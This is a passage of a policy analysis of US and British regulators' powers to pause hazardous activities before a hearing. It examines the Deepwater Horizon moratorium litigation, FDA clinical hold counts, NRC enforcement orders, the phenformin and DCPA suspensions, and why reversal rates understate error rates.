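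The second part of the test fits rare disasters poorly. At the chlorine plant, a failing valve had a 5% chance of bursting before the hearing. Even if both sides agreed that the valve was failing, a judge who took "likely" literally would leave the plant open, although the expected cost of waiting was five times the cost of closing. Section 13 probably avoids that result, because it requires only that the danger "could reasonably be expected" to kill or seriously hurt someone. A legislature that wants judges to approve pauses against unlikely catastrophes should write a similar trigger into the law and say clearly that it replaces the usual test.

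A judge's approval also does not guarantee compensation for a mistake. A private party that wins a preliminary injunction normally has to post security to cover the other side's losses if the injunction proves wrong, but the federal rules exempt the United States and its agencies.

### The deepwater drilling moratorium

On April 20, 2010, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers, and oil poured from the well for almost three months. The government's suspension of offshore drilling shows what a judge may demand of a pause that covers a whole industry, although the judge reviewed this one only after it was imposed. The Interior Department could suspend drilling on its own authority if there was a threat of "serious, irreparable, or immediate harm or damage" to life, property or the environment. So the companies, rather than the government, had to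 go to court and satisfy the four-part test.

On May 28 Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered a six-month halt to the drilling of new deepwater wells. The order stopped work on 33 wells and blocked permits for others, but did not affect wells already producing. Salazar relied on a safety report published the day before, which said seven experts identified by the National Academy of Engineering had peer-reviewed its recommendations. Five of them had never reviewed or agreed to the six-month halt. The Fifth Circuit's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2013) reports that an inspector general later found that White House officials had inappropriately changed the report after the review, though he attributed no wrongdoing to Interior. The law firm Miller & Chevalier quotes the objecting experts as saying the halt "will not measurably reduce risk further".

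Hornbeck Offshore Services, which ran supply vessels for the rigs, sued on June 7 with other companies. Judge Martin Feldman held a hearing on June 21 and granted an injunction the next day. In *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (E.D. La. 2010), he found that Interior had probably acted arbitrarily. The safety report contained no analysis of the danger from the 33 rigs, most of which had passed inspection since the explosion, and Feldman questioned whether one rig's failure made all the others dangerous. The report discussed the special risks of drilling below 1,000 feet, yet the halt applied below 500. Feldman also saw no sign that Salazar had considered suspending individual rigs until they met new safety rules.

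Feldman was right that the explanation was poor, but the demand for evidence about each rig is harder to defend. Nobody yet knew why the Deepwater Horizon had exploded, so nobody could say which other rigs shared the fault. An inspection under the existing rules would not reveal a problem that the rules had missed, and Feldman conceded that passing one might be irrelevant if the rules or the inspectors were inadequate. His question about aeroplanes has a better answer than he seems to have expected, since the FAA grounded every MD-11 before anyone knew why one had crashed, and inspectors then found the same part broken on other planes.

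All MD-11s had that part, though, and each plane could fly again once its operator had repaired it. Interior stopped rigs run by many companies, with different equipment and safety records, and gave them no way to earn an exemption. A pause on a whole category is easier to justify when everything in the category shares the suspected fault and each operator has a way to resume.

Another possible justification applied equally to every rig, whatever its safety record. The response to the BP spill was using all the available equipment for containing and cleaning up oil, so a second blowout might have met almost no response. Interior hinted at this argument in court in June and made it one of three main reasons for its second moratorium.

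### The second moratorium and the contempt ruling

The companies won an injunction within 15 days of suing, but Salazar announced that same day that he would issue a new order. An assistant secretary said the same at a meeting with the industry six days later, and one oil executive took this as a signal not to spend money on restarting. The rigs stayed idle, and on July 8 the appeals court refused to suspend the injunction, partly because there was no sign that drilling was about to resume.

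Interior issued the new moratorium on July 12. It defined the banned wells by type of blowout preventer instead of by depth. A blowout preventer is the equipment that seals a well in an emergency. The new moratorium was also set to run until November 30, but Interior could end it earlier if it resolved the safety problems. Salazar supported it with a 22-page memorandum and thousands of pages of documents. On September 1, the Eastern District of Louisiana found that the new moratorium covered "precisely the same rigs" as the first. Interior lifted it on October 12, shortly after issuing new rules on well design and blowout preventers.

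Feldman then held the department in contempt of court and awarded the companies about $530,000 in fees and costs. *Fifth Circuit reverses Gulf of Mexico moratorium contempt ruling* (2012), on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, called the contempt finding "beyond the pale". The Fifth Circuit reversed the finding in November 2012, and again in a revised opinion in April 2013. The court accepted that Interior had set out from the start to restore the halt. But the injunction rested only on the department's failure to explain its decision, and it barred enforcement of the May order but not a new order, even an identical one. Judge Jennifer Elrod dissented, warning that the decision might encourage parties to find creative ways around court orders.

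The majority's reading seems right, and it limits how much this kind of review can help a business. In Vanda's lawsuit over its dog study, too, the agency wrote better reasons and the activity stayed paused. If Interior had needed a judge's approval first, it probably would have failed to get it in May but might have succeeded with the July evidence. Drilling would then have continued for about six more weeks, when a second spill would have been hardest to contain.

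### Disputed losses

Feldman counted the loss of jobs and business among the reasons for his injunction. Estimates of how much the moratorium cost varied widely.

| Estimate for the Gulf | Jobs lost | Other losses |
|---|---|---|
| Interior Department, preliminary | 23,000 | |
| Mason, July 2010 | 8,000 | $2.1 billion in economic activity |
| Federal inter-agency report, September 2010 | Up to 8,000 to 12,000 | $1.8 billion in spending by drilling operators |
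| Mason, September 2010 | 19,536 | $5 billion in economic activity |

Joseph Mason, a finance professor at Louisiana State University, produced the July figures for the American Energy Alliance, an industry-friendly group, according to the Pelican Institute's *New Study Demonstrates Severity of Moratorium Impact*. His higher forecast appears in Van Ryan's *New Study* (2010), a post for the oil industry's main lobby. The government had an interest in a low number, and Louisiana officials complained that it had done its analysis only after imposing the halt, according to IADC's *Moratorium, Jobs, and Oil Revenue*.

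The inter-agency report, *Estimating the Economic Effects of the Deepwater Drilling Moratorium* (2010), drew on some actual data. Most rig operators kept their crews, although earlier studies had assumed they would dismiss everyone. Employment in the five Louisiana parishes that depended most on offshore drilling rose by 0.7% between April and July. By mid-September, only 820 people in three states were claiming unemployment benefits that they linked to the moratorium. That count leaves out the self-employed, and the authors expected small businesses to suffer most.

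Aldy (2014), in *The Labor Market Impacts of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill*, found that employment and wages had risen in Louisiana's oil-intensive parishes. This makes the largest forecasts hard to believe, but it does not mean that the moratorium was harmless. The clean-up brought money and work to the same parishes, and a deckhand's wages for collecting oil do not compensate the owner of an idle supply boat.

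### Depending on the agency

Judges have no inspectors, so they learn of a danger only if the agency finds it, takes it seriously and decides to sue. Requiring a court order therefore protects against an overeager agency but does little about a reluctant one. The 1970 act tries to address that reluctance by letting workers sue the Secretary of Labor for "arbitrarily or capriciously" failing to seek an order. A case from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic shows how little that right can help them.

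On May 19, 2020, workers at the Maid-Rite meatpacking plant in Pennsylvania told OSHA that they were in imminent danger because they had to stand shoulder to shoulder on the production line. OSHA first exchanged documents with the company, then inspected the plant on July 9, 51 days after the complaint. OSHA had told the company the day before that it was coming, to protect its inspectors from the virus. It found no imminent danger. The workers sued on July 22. The court held a hearing within ten days but did not dismiss the case until the following March, after OSHA had closed its investigation without a citation. In *Doe I v. Eugene Scalia* (2023), the Third Circuit held that workers can pursue such a suit only while OSHA's own proceedings are under way.

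OSHA may have been right about the plant, but no court decided whether it was. Most of the delay before the inspection would have happened even if inspectors could close plants themselves. But the ruling lets OSHA end such a lawsuit by finishing its own case, which weakens the main check on an agency that does not want to go to court.

The court's speed matters more when the danger is fast. At the chlorine plant, each day of waiting costs about $1 million in expected harm if the valve is bad, while a mistaken ten-day closure costs $2 million. Suppose half the closures an agency wants would be mistakes. If a judge takes a day to rule, the wait is worthwhile only if she catches more than half of those mistakes. If she takes 15 days, the time the companies in *Hornbeck* waited for their injunction, the wait is not worthwhile even if she catches them all. A judge who rules within an hour would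 need to catch only a few in every hundred, but she would probably have heard only from the agency and might not catch even those.

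## How often the powers are used

People who want agencies to go to a judge first assume that the agencies would otherwise stop too much. The workers at Maid-Rite complained of the opposite, that an agency would not act on a danger they had reported. Whether either complaint is right depends partly on how many activities regulators pause in a year and how many they could have paused. The powers range from clinical holds, which the FDA orders hundreds of times a year, to a power over approved drugs that the US government seems to have used once.

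### Clinical holds on new filings

The most detailed evidence comes from a study of every first-time IND that reached the FDA's drug center in fiscal 2013 (October 2012 to September 2013). The researchers searched the center's internal database and read its letters to sponsors rather than relying on company announcements. They counted holds imposed within 30 days of each filing, but not holds on trials that had already begun, and followed the held INDs for a year.

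The center received 1,410 first-time INDs and placed 125 of them, or 8.9%, on hold. Companies filed about half of the INDs, and academic or other researchers filed the rest. The center held INDs from both groups at about the same rate. It held 11.8% of the INDs for rare diseases and 8.3% of the others.

Many sponsors received more than one reason for a hold. Problems with the clinical plan contributed to 67 of the 125 holds, product quality to 60 and animal toxicology to 39. The study's summary ranks product quality first, but it led only among holds with a single type of reason, by 35 to 34.

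Few of these holds followed any sign of harm in people, since most of the trials had not started. Of the 67 clinical holds, 62 concerned weak safeguards, such as missing rules on when to stop dosing a patient. The other five concerned a known hazard of the drug or its class that the sponsor had not addressed. In 22 of the 60 quality holds, the sponsor had not supplied a proper certificate of analysis, a laboratory's statement of what a batch contains. Seven applications lacked all or major parts of the manufacturing section. Evidence of danger was more common in the toxicology holds, about a third of which involved effects in animals that the reviewers considered unacceptable.

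Within a year the FDA had released 64 of the 125 INDs, or 51%, after a median of 111 days. It released 76% of those for rare diseases and 45% of the others. The researchers concluded that sponsors could often fix the problems fairly quickly. But the median understates the typical wait because it leaves out the 61 INDs that the FDA did not release within the year. The median wait among all 125 would be that of the second slowest of the 64 releases. The slowest took 341 days, so a typical held IND probably waited most of a year.

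Later work suggests that 2013 was not unusual. Awesome Capital's *Is the FDA Pressing Pause on More Cancer Trials?* (2024), a repost of a Medscape article, describes an FDA analysis of 956 cancer products whose sponsors filed INDs between 2014 and 2017. The agency placed holds on 75 (7.8%), two thirds of them before a Phase 1 trial began. Sponsors with little clinical trial experience received holds more often. The complaints about paperwork have also persisted. In *An Analysis of Pharmaceutical Quality Deficiencies Responsible for Clinical Holds*, Chatterjee, Yang and colleagues examined quality problems in 358 held INDs from the five years to June 2021, or about 72 a year, compared with 60 quality holds in fiscal 2013.

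### Why the totals disagree

The FDA's yearly totals are larger because they include holds on trials already under way. The Wall Street Journal counted 747 holds in 2022 up to mid-December, using FDA data, some of it obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The average was 664 a year from 2017 to 2021 and 557 a year in the five years before that, according to the article as republished by the Center for Genetics and Society.

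These figures do not match those for the FDA's two main centers. Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023) gives 380 holds at the drug center in fiscal 2022 (259 full and 121 partial) and 115 at the biologics center in calendar 2022. The total, 495, is 252 fewer than the Journal found.

Neither the difference between fiscal and calendar years nor one unusual year can explain a gap that large. In the decade or so to 2022, the drug center imposed at most 380 holds in a year, and the biologics center imposed at most 147 on cell and gene therapies and at most 95 on other products. Those peaks fell in different years, but even their sum, 622, is less than the Journal's average for 2017 to 2021.

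So the Journal was probably counting something else. One IND can cover several trials, and a hold that stops three of them might count as one or as three. The FDA's other totals also depend on definitions. The FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* reports that the drug center received over 3,000 INDs in 2025, but *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic IND Receipts* puts the figure at 1,960. The smaller count leaves out expanded access, in which patients receive an experimental drug outside a trial, which presumably accounts for much of the difference.

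The Journal's trend is more useful than its totals, if the Journal counted holds the same way each year. Awesome Capital reports that holds rose by 66% between 2014 and 2021, while applications rose by 43%. Holds per application therefore rose by about 16% (1.66 / 1.43 ≈ 1.16). Most of the growth in holds came from sponsors filing more applications, and the rest could reflect stricter reviewers or riskier drugs.

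Holds on cell and gene therapies fell from 147 in 2018 to 70 in 2022, while the drug center's holds rose from 234 to 380. This is evidence against the Journal's explanation that holds increased because the industry moved into cell and gene therapy.

The biologics center's hold rate then fell further. It was 26% of INDs in fiscal 2021, 22% in 2022, 13% in 2023 and 8.4% by the third quarter of 2024, according to RAPS's *FDA official offers insights on clinical holds, use of AI at CBER* (2024). Christopher Joneckis, an FDA official, attributed the decline to earlier meetings with sponsors, new procedures for imposing holds and better staff training. In a study reported by Inside Health Policy (2025), current and former FDA officials also credited a pilot program in 2023 and 2024 with reducing holds on gene therapies.

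The rate of holds fell by two thirds in three years while the legal grounds stayed the same, which is fairly good evidence that the center had been imposing many holds it could have avoided. In March 2023 two members of Congress, Brett Guthrie and Anna Eshoo, complained that it was imposing holds for problems it could have settled by talking to the sponsor. The fall does not show that patients got the drugs sooner, because a sponsor that spends six months repairing its plan before filing has still waited six months, and the count of holds does not include that delay.

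Marc Scheineson, a lawyer and former FDA official, told Pink Sheet of reviewers who begin asking questions on day 29, and said that after several rounds "some trials never go off clinical hold". The article also reports a suspicion that the agency uses such questions to gain time because 30 days is too short for a review. The fiscal 2013 study can't confirm or rule this out, because it did not separate files that were deficient from those the agency needed more time to review.

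Outsiders can rarely check how often the FDA imposes clinical holds, because neither the agency nor the sponsor has to announce them. One review found only 33 announced holds on certain cell and gene therapies from 2020 to 2022, when the FDA's biologics center probably imposed more than 200 on cell and gene therapies in all. Announced holds are also skewed towards safety problems. Of 39 publicly disclosed holds on cancer drugs between 2016 and 2021, 29 concerned toxicity. The FDA's hold letters more often ask for a missing document or a better plan than respond to injuries or deaths. In 2017 Joshua Sharfstein, a former deputy commissioner of the FDA, and colleagues proposed that the agency disclose every hold and summarise its reasons within ten days.

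### One ban in a year of nuclear enforcement

The NRC has thousands of licensees and hardly ever orders one to stop. In 2024, according to its *Enforcement Program Annual Report* for that year, the agency took 73 escalated enforcement actions, its term for formal action on the more serious violations. Of these, 54 were notices of violation without a fine, 14 were notices with a proposed fine, and five were orders.

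Three of the orders confirmed settlements that the recipients had reached with the agency in mediation, and one imposed a fine of $17,500. Only the fifth resembled the order against Joseph Shea. In December 2024 the NRC banned David Huey, a manager at an inspection company, from licensed work for three years because he had deliberately sent out a radiographer without the required second qualified person. The ban took effect immediately (NRC, 2024). No order suspended a company's operations, and nobody had a hearing on an enforcement action that year.

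The figures for 2025 look much the same. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026) counts 71 escalated actions, of which 56 were notices without fines and 12 were notices with fines, so at most three were orders. At least one of the agency's orders that year was a settlement. The NRC's *In the Matter of International Isotopes, Inc.; Confirmatory Order Modifying License* (2025) is labeled "Effective Upon Issuance" although the company had agreed to it. Counting pauses by searching for that label would therefore give too high a number.

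The NRC has less need to order reactors to shut down because their licences include technical specifications, which require the operator to repair certain faults within a set time or shut down without waiting for an order. The NRC may agree not to enforce these rules when following them would be riskier than carrying on, for instance because it would abruptly change the plant's operation. The NRC reported that it did so five times in 2024, which is more often than it stopped anyone by order that year.

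### Phenformin and DCPA

In 1962 Congress gave the health secretary the power to suspend an approved drug immediately if it poses an imminent hazard to the public, and barred the secretary from delegating that power. Joseph Califano used it in July 1977 against phenformin, a diabetes pill. The drug could cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half of the patients who developed it. The previous October, the FDA's advisers had recommended taking phenformin off the market. Califano's order still gave doctors 90 days to move their patients to other treatments. No secretary appears to have used the power since.

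The EPA has a similar power to suspend a pesticide before a hearing. On August 6, 2024, it issued an emergency order suspending DCPA, a weedkiller that farmers used on crops such as broccoli and onions. This was its first emergency suspension of a pesticide in almost 40 years.

In 2013 the EPA told AMVAC, the manufacturer of DCPA, to supply more than 20 studies by January 2016, including one on how the chemical affects the thyroid before and after birth. AMVAC submitted the thyroid study in August 2022, four months after the EPA threatened to suspend the product for missing data. In May 2023 the agency published its assessment, estimating that pregnant workers who handled DCPA could receive 4 to 20 times the exposure it considered safe for a fetus, whose brain development depends on the mother's thyroid hormones.

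The EPA suspended DCPA in August 2023, after a hearing, but only because AMVAC had not submitted other required studies. The agency lifted the suspension in November, once the company had sent enough of them, even though it had published evidence six months earlier that the product was dangerous. It issued the emergency order nine months after lifting the suspension.

These powers can influence companies even when regulators rarely use them, because a company that expects a suspension will often withdraw its product first to protect its reputation and limit lawsuits. Merck, for example, took its painkiller Vioxx off the market itself in 2004. But a threat works only if the company believes it, and after almost 40 years without an emergency suspension, AMVAC had little reason to expect one.

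### The counts side by side

| Regime | Trigger, in brief | Latest count | Denominator | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA clinical hold, drug center | Risk to participants, or too little information | 380 (fiscal 2022) | 15,124 INDs with activity (2025) | Pink Sheet; FDA |
| FDA clinical hold, biologics center | The same | 115 (2022) | Hold rate 22% of INDs (fiscal 2022), later 8.4% | Pink Sheet; RAPS |
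| NRC order stopping someone's work | Adequate evidence, plus urgency or wilfulness | 1 (2024) | 73 escalated actions | NRC |
| Emergency suspension of a pesticide | Imminent hazard that cannot wait for a hearing | 1 (2024), the first in almost 40 years | All registered pesticides | EPA's 2024 order |
| Suspension of an approved drug | Imminent hazard to public health | 1 (1977), apparently none since | All approved drugs | Califano's 1977 order |

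The drug center's hold rate of about 2.5% is rough because the denominator, which comes from the FDA's *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic INDs with Activity*, is three years newer than the count of holds.

Inspectors use their powers much more often than the NRC does. British inspectors served a few thousand prohibition notices a year during the 2010s, and American mine inspectors probably issue several hundred imminent danger orders in a typical year. The FAA's emergency orders against certificates are also fairly routine. AVweb reported 24 petitions for the NTSB's new review in 2000, and not every certificate holder petitions.

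The EPA's use of its powers over new chemicals is harder to summarize because the law changed. By 2005 the agency had acted to reduce the risks of about 3,500 of the 32,000 new chemicals it had reviewed, or 11%, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Only some of those actions were Section 5(e) orders, which have become a much more common outcome since the 2016 amendments.

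### A high trigger or a routine gate

Two factors could explain these differences. The first is the threshold for ordering a pause, since regulators often find that information is missing but seldom find an imminent hazard. The second is whether the pause is part of a routine approval process, in which the operator must submit its plans to the regulator before going ahead. Clinical holds have both a low threshold and an approval process, while the suspension of an approved drug has neither, so comparing these two powers cannot show which factor matters more.

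The drug center's own holds offer a better test, because the FDA applies the same grounds to a new trial and a running one. In fiscal 2013 the center held 8.9% of first-time INDs within a month. Its total for that year should lie somewhere between 198 and 380, the lowest and highest figures that Pink Sheet found over 12 years. Subtracting the 125 holds on new filings leaves between 73 and 255 holds, spread over the other 8,813 INDs with activity that year. That works out at

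73 / 8,813 ≈ 0.8% to 255 / 8,813 ≈ 2.9%

The FDA held new filings at three to eleven times the rate of INDs that had already passed initial review, under the same legal trigger. Some difference is expected, since an IND that has passed one review should have fewer faults left. But officials also work differently at the two stages. They must read each new filing and decide by day 30, whereas they return to a running trial mainly when the sponsor reports a problem or changes its plans.

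How demanding the legal standard is also affects how often a power is used. The EPA reviewed new chemicals before they could enter the market both before and after 2016, but it issued more orders once the law told it to act on insufficient information. Still, a standard's wording can be a poor guide to how often the power is used. "Imminent danger" in a mine and "imminent hazard" from a medicine sound about equally demanding, yet the mine standard leads to hundreds of orders, while the medicine standard has led to only one in more than 60 years.

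The disruption each order causes and the rank of the official who issues it probably explain much of that contrast. A mine inspector can see the hazard and may close one section for only an afternoon. A health secretary has to take a medicine away from every patient in the country, on statistical evidence, and defend the decision personally. Prior review does not explain why mine orders are common, because the inspectors go to the mines. They do so on a schedule, though, so like the FDA's reviewers they have to look whether or not anyone has complained.

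The DCPA case separates the two explanations most clearly. The EPA could suspend a pesticide if its maker failed to supply required data, without proving an imminent hazard. That threshold was about as low as the FDA's, and AMVAC, DCPA's maker, had met it by January 2016, when its studies were due. But DCPA was already on sale, and no deadline forced the agency to decide whether sales should continue. The EPA waited until April 2022 to threaten a suspension. A drug sponsor that left out an equally important toxicity study would probably have received a clinical hold within 30 days.

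## How often pauses are overturned, and what that shows

A regulator that rarely pauses an activity can still be wrong in most of the cases where it does. Supporters of pausing first usually reply that a later hearing will correct the mistakes, and an agency that rarely loses those hearings can cite its record as proof that it rarely errs. How well the record supports that claim depends on who requests a review, what the reviewer may consider, and whether the pause is still in force when the ruling comes.

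### Five ways a pause can end

A reviewer may overturn a pause or narrow it. The regulator may lift it or settle with the recipient. Otherwise the pause expires, or becomes moot because events have left nothing for a reviewer to decide. If a challenge fails, the pause continues until something else ends it.

Overturning a pause does not show that the suspicion was false. The commissioners found the NRC's evidence against Joseph Shea inadequate, but nobody decided whether he had retaliated. The ban on David Geisen, the former Davis-Besse employee, stayed in force until a board set it aside in August 2009, and the commissioners affirmed that ruling in 2010. His criminal conviction could still have been right, because the jury did not have to find that he had actual knowledge. Overturning a pause also does not always restart the activity. After the companies in *Hornbeck* won their injunction,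 the rigs stayed idle and the government issued a new moratorium.

Pauses that are narrowed on appeal are hard to count. If an inspector shuts down ten machines and a British tribunal allows nine back into use, the employer has mostly won, but a clerk could reasonably record that the tribunal affirmed the notice with changes.

A regulator sometimes has to lift a pause before anyone has ruled on it. The NRC (2002) notes in a digest of its case law that the agency must end an immediate shutdown once the concerns behind it have been adequately addressed. It must do so even if its boards are still considering the restart, unless the remaining issues affect health and safety. The rule comes from a 1985 decision about the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which had stayed shut since the 1979 accident at the neighbouring reactor. The rule spares the operator an unnecessary wait, but it also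 means fewer rulings on whether shutdowns were justified.

Some pauses end in a way that could count as either lifted or overturned. For example, leaders of the FDA's drug center removed the 90-dose limit on Vanda's motion sickness trial after the company filed a formal dispute. The agency ended its own pause, but it did so after senior officials reviewed the case at Vanda's request. It seems better to count this as overturned, because otherwise an agency that corrected all its mistakes through internal appeals would appear to have made none.

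In March 1994 the NRC barred Hartsell Phillips from licensed work, with immediate effect, and Phillips asked for a hearing. Eighteen months later Phillips withdrew the request under a settlement with the staff. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board (1995) adopted the settlement as its own order, then dismissed the case. Outsiders can't tell from a settlement like this which side had the better evidence. Even when the staff's case is weak, they may offer a shorter ban to avoid losing, and the recipient may accept it to avoid another year of waiting.

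A recipient who obeys an order can also lose the chance of a ruling on it. Advanced Medical Systems, an Ohio company, complied with an NRC order to clean up its contaminated premises. According to the NRC digest, whether the order had been justified then became moot. Short pauses, like the 15-day suspension in *Barchi*, can run out before anyone rules on them.

### What reviewers have decided

The clearest count of overturned pauses covers the FAA's emergency orders against certificates. AVweb followed the first 24 petitions for the NTSB's five-day review, up to October 2000, and none succeeded. The NTSB's chief judge, William Fowler, heard all of them. He denied 18 and rejected the other six on procedural grounds. Of those six, one arrived late, two lacked a copy of the order, and three gave no specific reasons.

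Fowler had to assume that the FAA's allegations were true, so the result would probably still have been zero out of 24 if half of them had been false. When AVweb's writer asked him what could ever justify suspending an order, he thought for a few moments and said, "It would be hard to think of any".

One of the 18 denials shows how a mistaken emergency order could be upheld. An aircraft dispatcher named Baird had trained at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University and worked for Continental Airlines. In an audit, the FAA found that the university's records did not prove she had completed enough hours. She promptly sent the agency certified details of her training, which AVweb thought settled the matter. The FAA did not reply for about five months and then suspended her certificate as an emergency. Fowler called the silence "quite dismaying" but upheld the emergency finding, because he had to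 accept the FAA's claim that nobody could establish her qualifications.

The same audit offers rare evidence of how often people ask for a review. It led to about 35 actions against certificates, and the recipients filed four of the 24 petitions. That is roughly one recipient in nine, or a larger share if some of the 35 actions were not emergency orders.

The NTSB's *Practice and procedures* (2003) changed the test for judging an emergency, so the early count is weak evidence of how the current review performs. The judges still assume the FAA's facts are true. When the NTSB reconsidered its rules in 2012, some commenters said this assumption made the review "fundamentally unfair", while the FAA urged the NTSB to leave the test alone. According to NBAA (2012), a business aviation group, the NTSB declined to make substantial changes.

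The full hearing is a better place to look for mistakes, because the FAA has to prove its allegations there. AVweb's *Reviewing NTSB Appeals in 2002* covers 79 decisions by the full board in aviation cases of every kind, most of which probably involved no emergency. The FAA won 63 of them, or about 80%, and the people it had charged won 15. But the FAA won only about a quarter of the appeals it brought itself, much the same share as its opponents won of theirs. Its success rate therefore depends heavily on whether one counts all the decisions or only its own appeals.

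The outcome of a case can also change on appeal. The FAA revoked Melissa Andrzejewski's commercial pilot licence by emergency order. According to Circuit Judge Bea's opinion on her further appeal, an administrative law judge ruled for her after a hearing, but the NTSB reversed that ruling. Her revocation would therefore count as overturned in a tally of judges' rulings but as upheld in a tally of NTSB decisions.

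NRC boards have dealt with the quick challenge to immediate effectiveness in at least six cases since the procedure began in 1992. The cases involved St. Joseph Radiology, Eastern Testing, Aharon Ben-Haim, United Evaluation Services, Safety Light and Shea. Shea won, but these cases don't establish a success rate of one in six, because the NRC digest, which names the first three, is organised by legal question and mostly records the rule a case produced, leaving out who won.

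Those rules favor the staff but don't guarantee that they win. In the 1996 Eastern Testing case, the board said that it could not rely on a source of doubtful character without independent support, and that a relative's word might not count as such support. But it also said that boards should normally believe what an inspector personally saw. A year later, in Ben-Haim's case, a board said that even if a recipient shows that the facts are in dispute, the staff may still have had adequate evidence.

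The staff's best-documented win began under the older procedure. They suspended the licence of Advanced Medical Systems because they feared that untrained employees were servicing radiotherapy machines, whose radioactive sources could deliver a lethal dose. A board upheld the order in 1990, as did the commissioners in 1994 and a federal appeals court in 1995. The commissioners required only a reasonable threat of harm, judged on what the staff knew when they acted. They let the board consider only the evidence that the staff had gathered before the order, but also said that the staff could use later evidence to defend it. It therefore seems that later evidence could more easily help uphold an order than overturn it.

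Recipients who win a ruling at the NRC don't get immediate relief either, because the ruling takes effect only after the commissioners act. In 2014 two industry groups asked the NRC to let such rulings take effect at once unless the commissioners agreed to suspend them. The agency declined in its 2015 final rule, saying that the request went beyond the changes it had proposed.

For mines, British workplaces and drug trials, the decided cases described earlier are too few and too unusual to show how often pauses are overturned. A mine operator gains little by contesting a withdrawal order once the crew is back at work, because the order carries no fine of its own. Chevron's case reached the UK Supreme Court because courts in Scotland and England disagreed about later evidence, so it does not show how often inspectors are wrong. Vanda lost its lawsuit over the dog study and won its dispute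 over motion sickness, but two outcomes are too few to estimate a rate for an agency whose drug center has imposed 380 holds in a single year.

| Regime | Challenges | Overturned | Main limit of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA emergency findings, 2000 | 24 petitions | 0 | The judge assumed the FAA's facts were true, and the test has since changed |
| NRC immediate effectiveness, 1992 to 2020 | At least 6 cases | At least 1 (Shea) | The NRC's digest mostly omits who won |
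| Mine withdrawal orders | Leading cases only | No rate | Reviewers ask whether the inspector was reasonable |
| British prohibition notices | Leading cases only | At least 1 (Chevron) | The case turned on a disputed point of law |
| FDA clinical holds | 2, both by Vanda | 1, inside the agency | A single company and a single drug |

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

The number of pauses overturned can be far lower than the number in which the suspected danger did not exist. Suppose a regulator orders 1,000 pauses over ten years, and in 200 of them the danger did not exist. Recipients challenge 50 of the 1,000, and reviewers overturn 20.

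| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of challenges that succeed | 20 / 50 | 40% |
| Share of all pauses overturned | 20 / 1,000 | 2% |
| True error rate | 200 / 1,000 | 20% |

The agency's critics would quote the 40% and the agency would quote the 2%. If the reviewers were right about all 20, they corrected one wrong pause in ten and left 180 uncorrected. At most 30 of those 180 were challenged unsuccessfully, so at least 150 never reached a reviewer.

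Few people challenge pauses, partly because of the work involved. Shea needed a law firm, an affidavit and a motion of almost 50 pages, all within a month. He had good reason to make the effort, since a judge in Geisen's case had called a ban of this kind a "career death sentence". A workshop owner has no such reason when an inspector closes the shop for an afternoon. Drug companies have a further reason not to challenge a hold, because the agency that imposed it will later decide whether they can sell the drug, and many would rather run the missing experiment.

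The people who challenge a pause are not a fair sample. Those with strong cases are more likely to challenge, which raises the success rate. But an agency that knows it is about to lose may settle, which lowers the rate. If the regulator in the example had made the same number of mistakes but settled with 10 of the 20 winners, reviewers would have overturned the pause in 10 of the remaining 40 challenges, or 25%.

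Deference to the agency further lowers the rate at which reviewers overturn pauses. If the reviewers had assumed that the agency's facts were true, as the NTSB's judges do in the five-day review, they might have overturned two pauses out of 50 instead of 20. Chevron's notice would probably have been upheld under the English rule that the Supreme Court rejected, because nobody had tested the metal when the inspectors served the notice. A board can also uphold an NRC order because a violation was wilful, without finding any danger.

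Many pauses end before a reviewer could rule on them. Among new INDs that the FDA held in fiscal 2013 and released within a year, the median wait was 111 days, while Vanda's lawsuit took about a year.

In real life nobody has the figure of 200. An outsider would know only that recipients challenged 50 pauses out of 1,000 and won 20 times. Even if every ruling was correct, the true error rate could be as low as 2%, if all 950 unchallenged pauses were sound, or as high as

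(20 + 950) / 1,000 = 97%

if all of them were mistakes. Narrowing that range takes information about the pauses that nobody challenged.

Individual reversals are still useful because the reviewer has to explain what went wrong. The ruling for Shea exposed a misreading of the word "knowingly". On the day the NRC's staff rescinded his ban, they cited the same ruling when they withdrew a notice accusing his colleague Erin Henderson of deliberate misconduct, according to the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board. Henderson's notice was not a pause, but a ruling could undo other pauses in the same way, and a count of reversals would not include them. A change in the success rate of challenges can also be informative if the test and the kinds of people who bring challenges have stayed the same. A jump from 40% to 80%, for example, would be a good reason to examine how officials were deciding.

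### Measuring mistakes directly

An agency would have to define error before measuring it. A pause can be wrong because the evidence fell short of the trigger when the official acted, or because the danger turned out not to exist. An inspector who closes a mine section over a cracked roof makes only the second kind of mistake if engineers later drill into the roof and find it sound. Shea's ban was a mistake of the first kind but perhaps not of the second. An agency should record both kinds, the first to show whether officials are following the law and the second to help a legislature decide whether the trigger is set at the right level.

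The most useful data would be a later finding, for every pause, by someone other than the official who ordered it, on whether the suspected danger was real. Physical hazards are the easiest to check, because someone can take the valve apart or test the stairs, as Chevron did. The MD-11 grounding produced such data almost by accident, because each plane needed an inspection before it could fly. UPS found fractured bearing races on three of its 26 planes.

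Nobody could have known which three planes had the fault without inspecting all 26, so the grounding wasn't wrong for the other 23 merely because they turned out not to have it. Whether a chance of about one in nine justified the stop depends on how likely a fractured race was to bring a plane down and how much harm the grounding did.

An agency without the resources to investigate every pause could investigate a random sample. In the invented example, an independent panel might draw 100 of the 1,000 pauses, whether or not they were challenged, and study what later came to light about each. If it found 20 mistakes, the usual 95% margin of error would put the share of all pauses that were mistaken between about 12% and 28%. That range is far narrower than 2% to 97%, and the panel would examine only twice as many cases as the reviewers did.

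Holds for missing information should be judged differently, by how often the missing work reveals something that changes the trial. The FDA can be right to ask for a study that later finds nothing. If one study in three changes the trial, the holds are probably worth a good deal of delay, but if only one in 300 does, the FDA should perhaps ask for less. These figures would leave out abandoned drugs, because a company that gives up never runs the study, and those may be the drugs whose makers most expected bad news.

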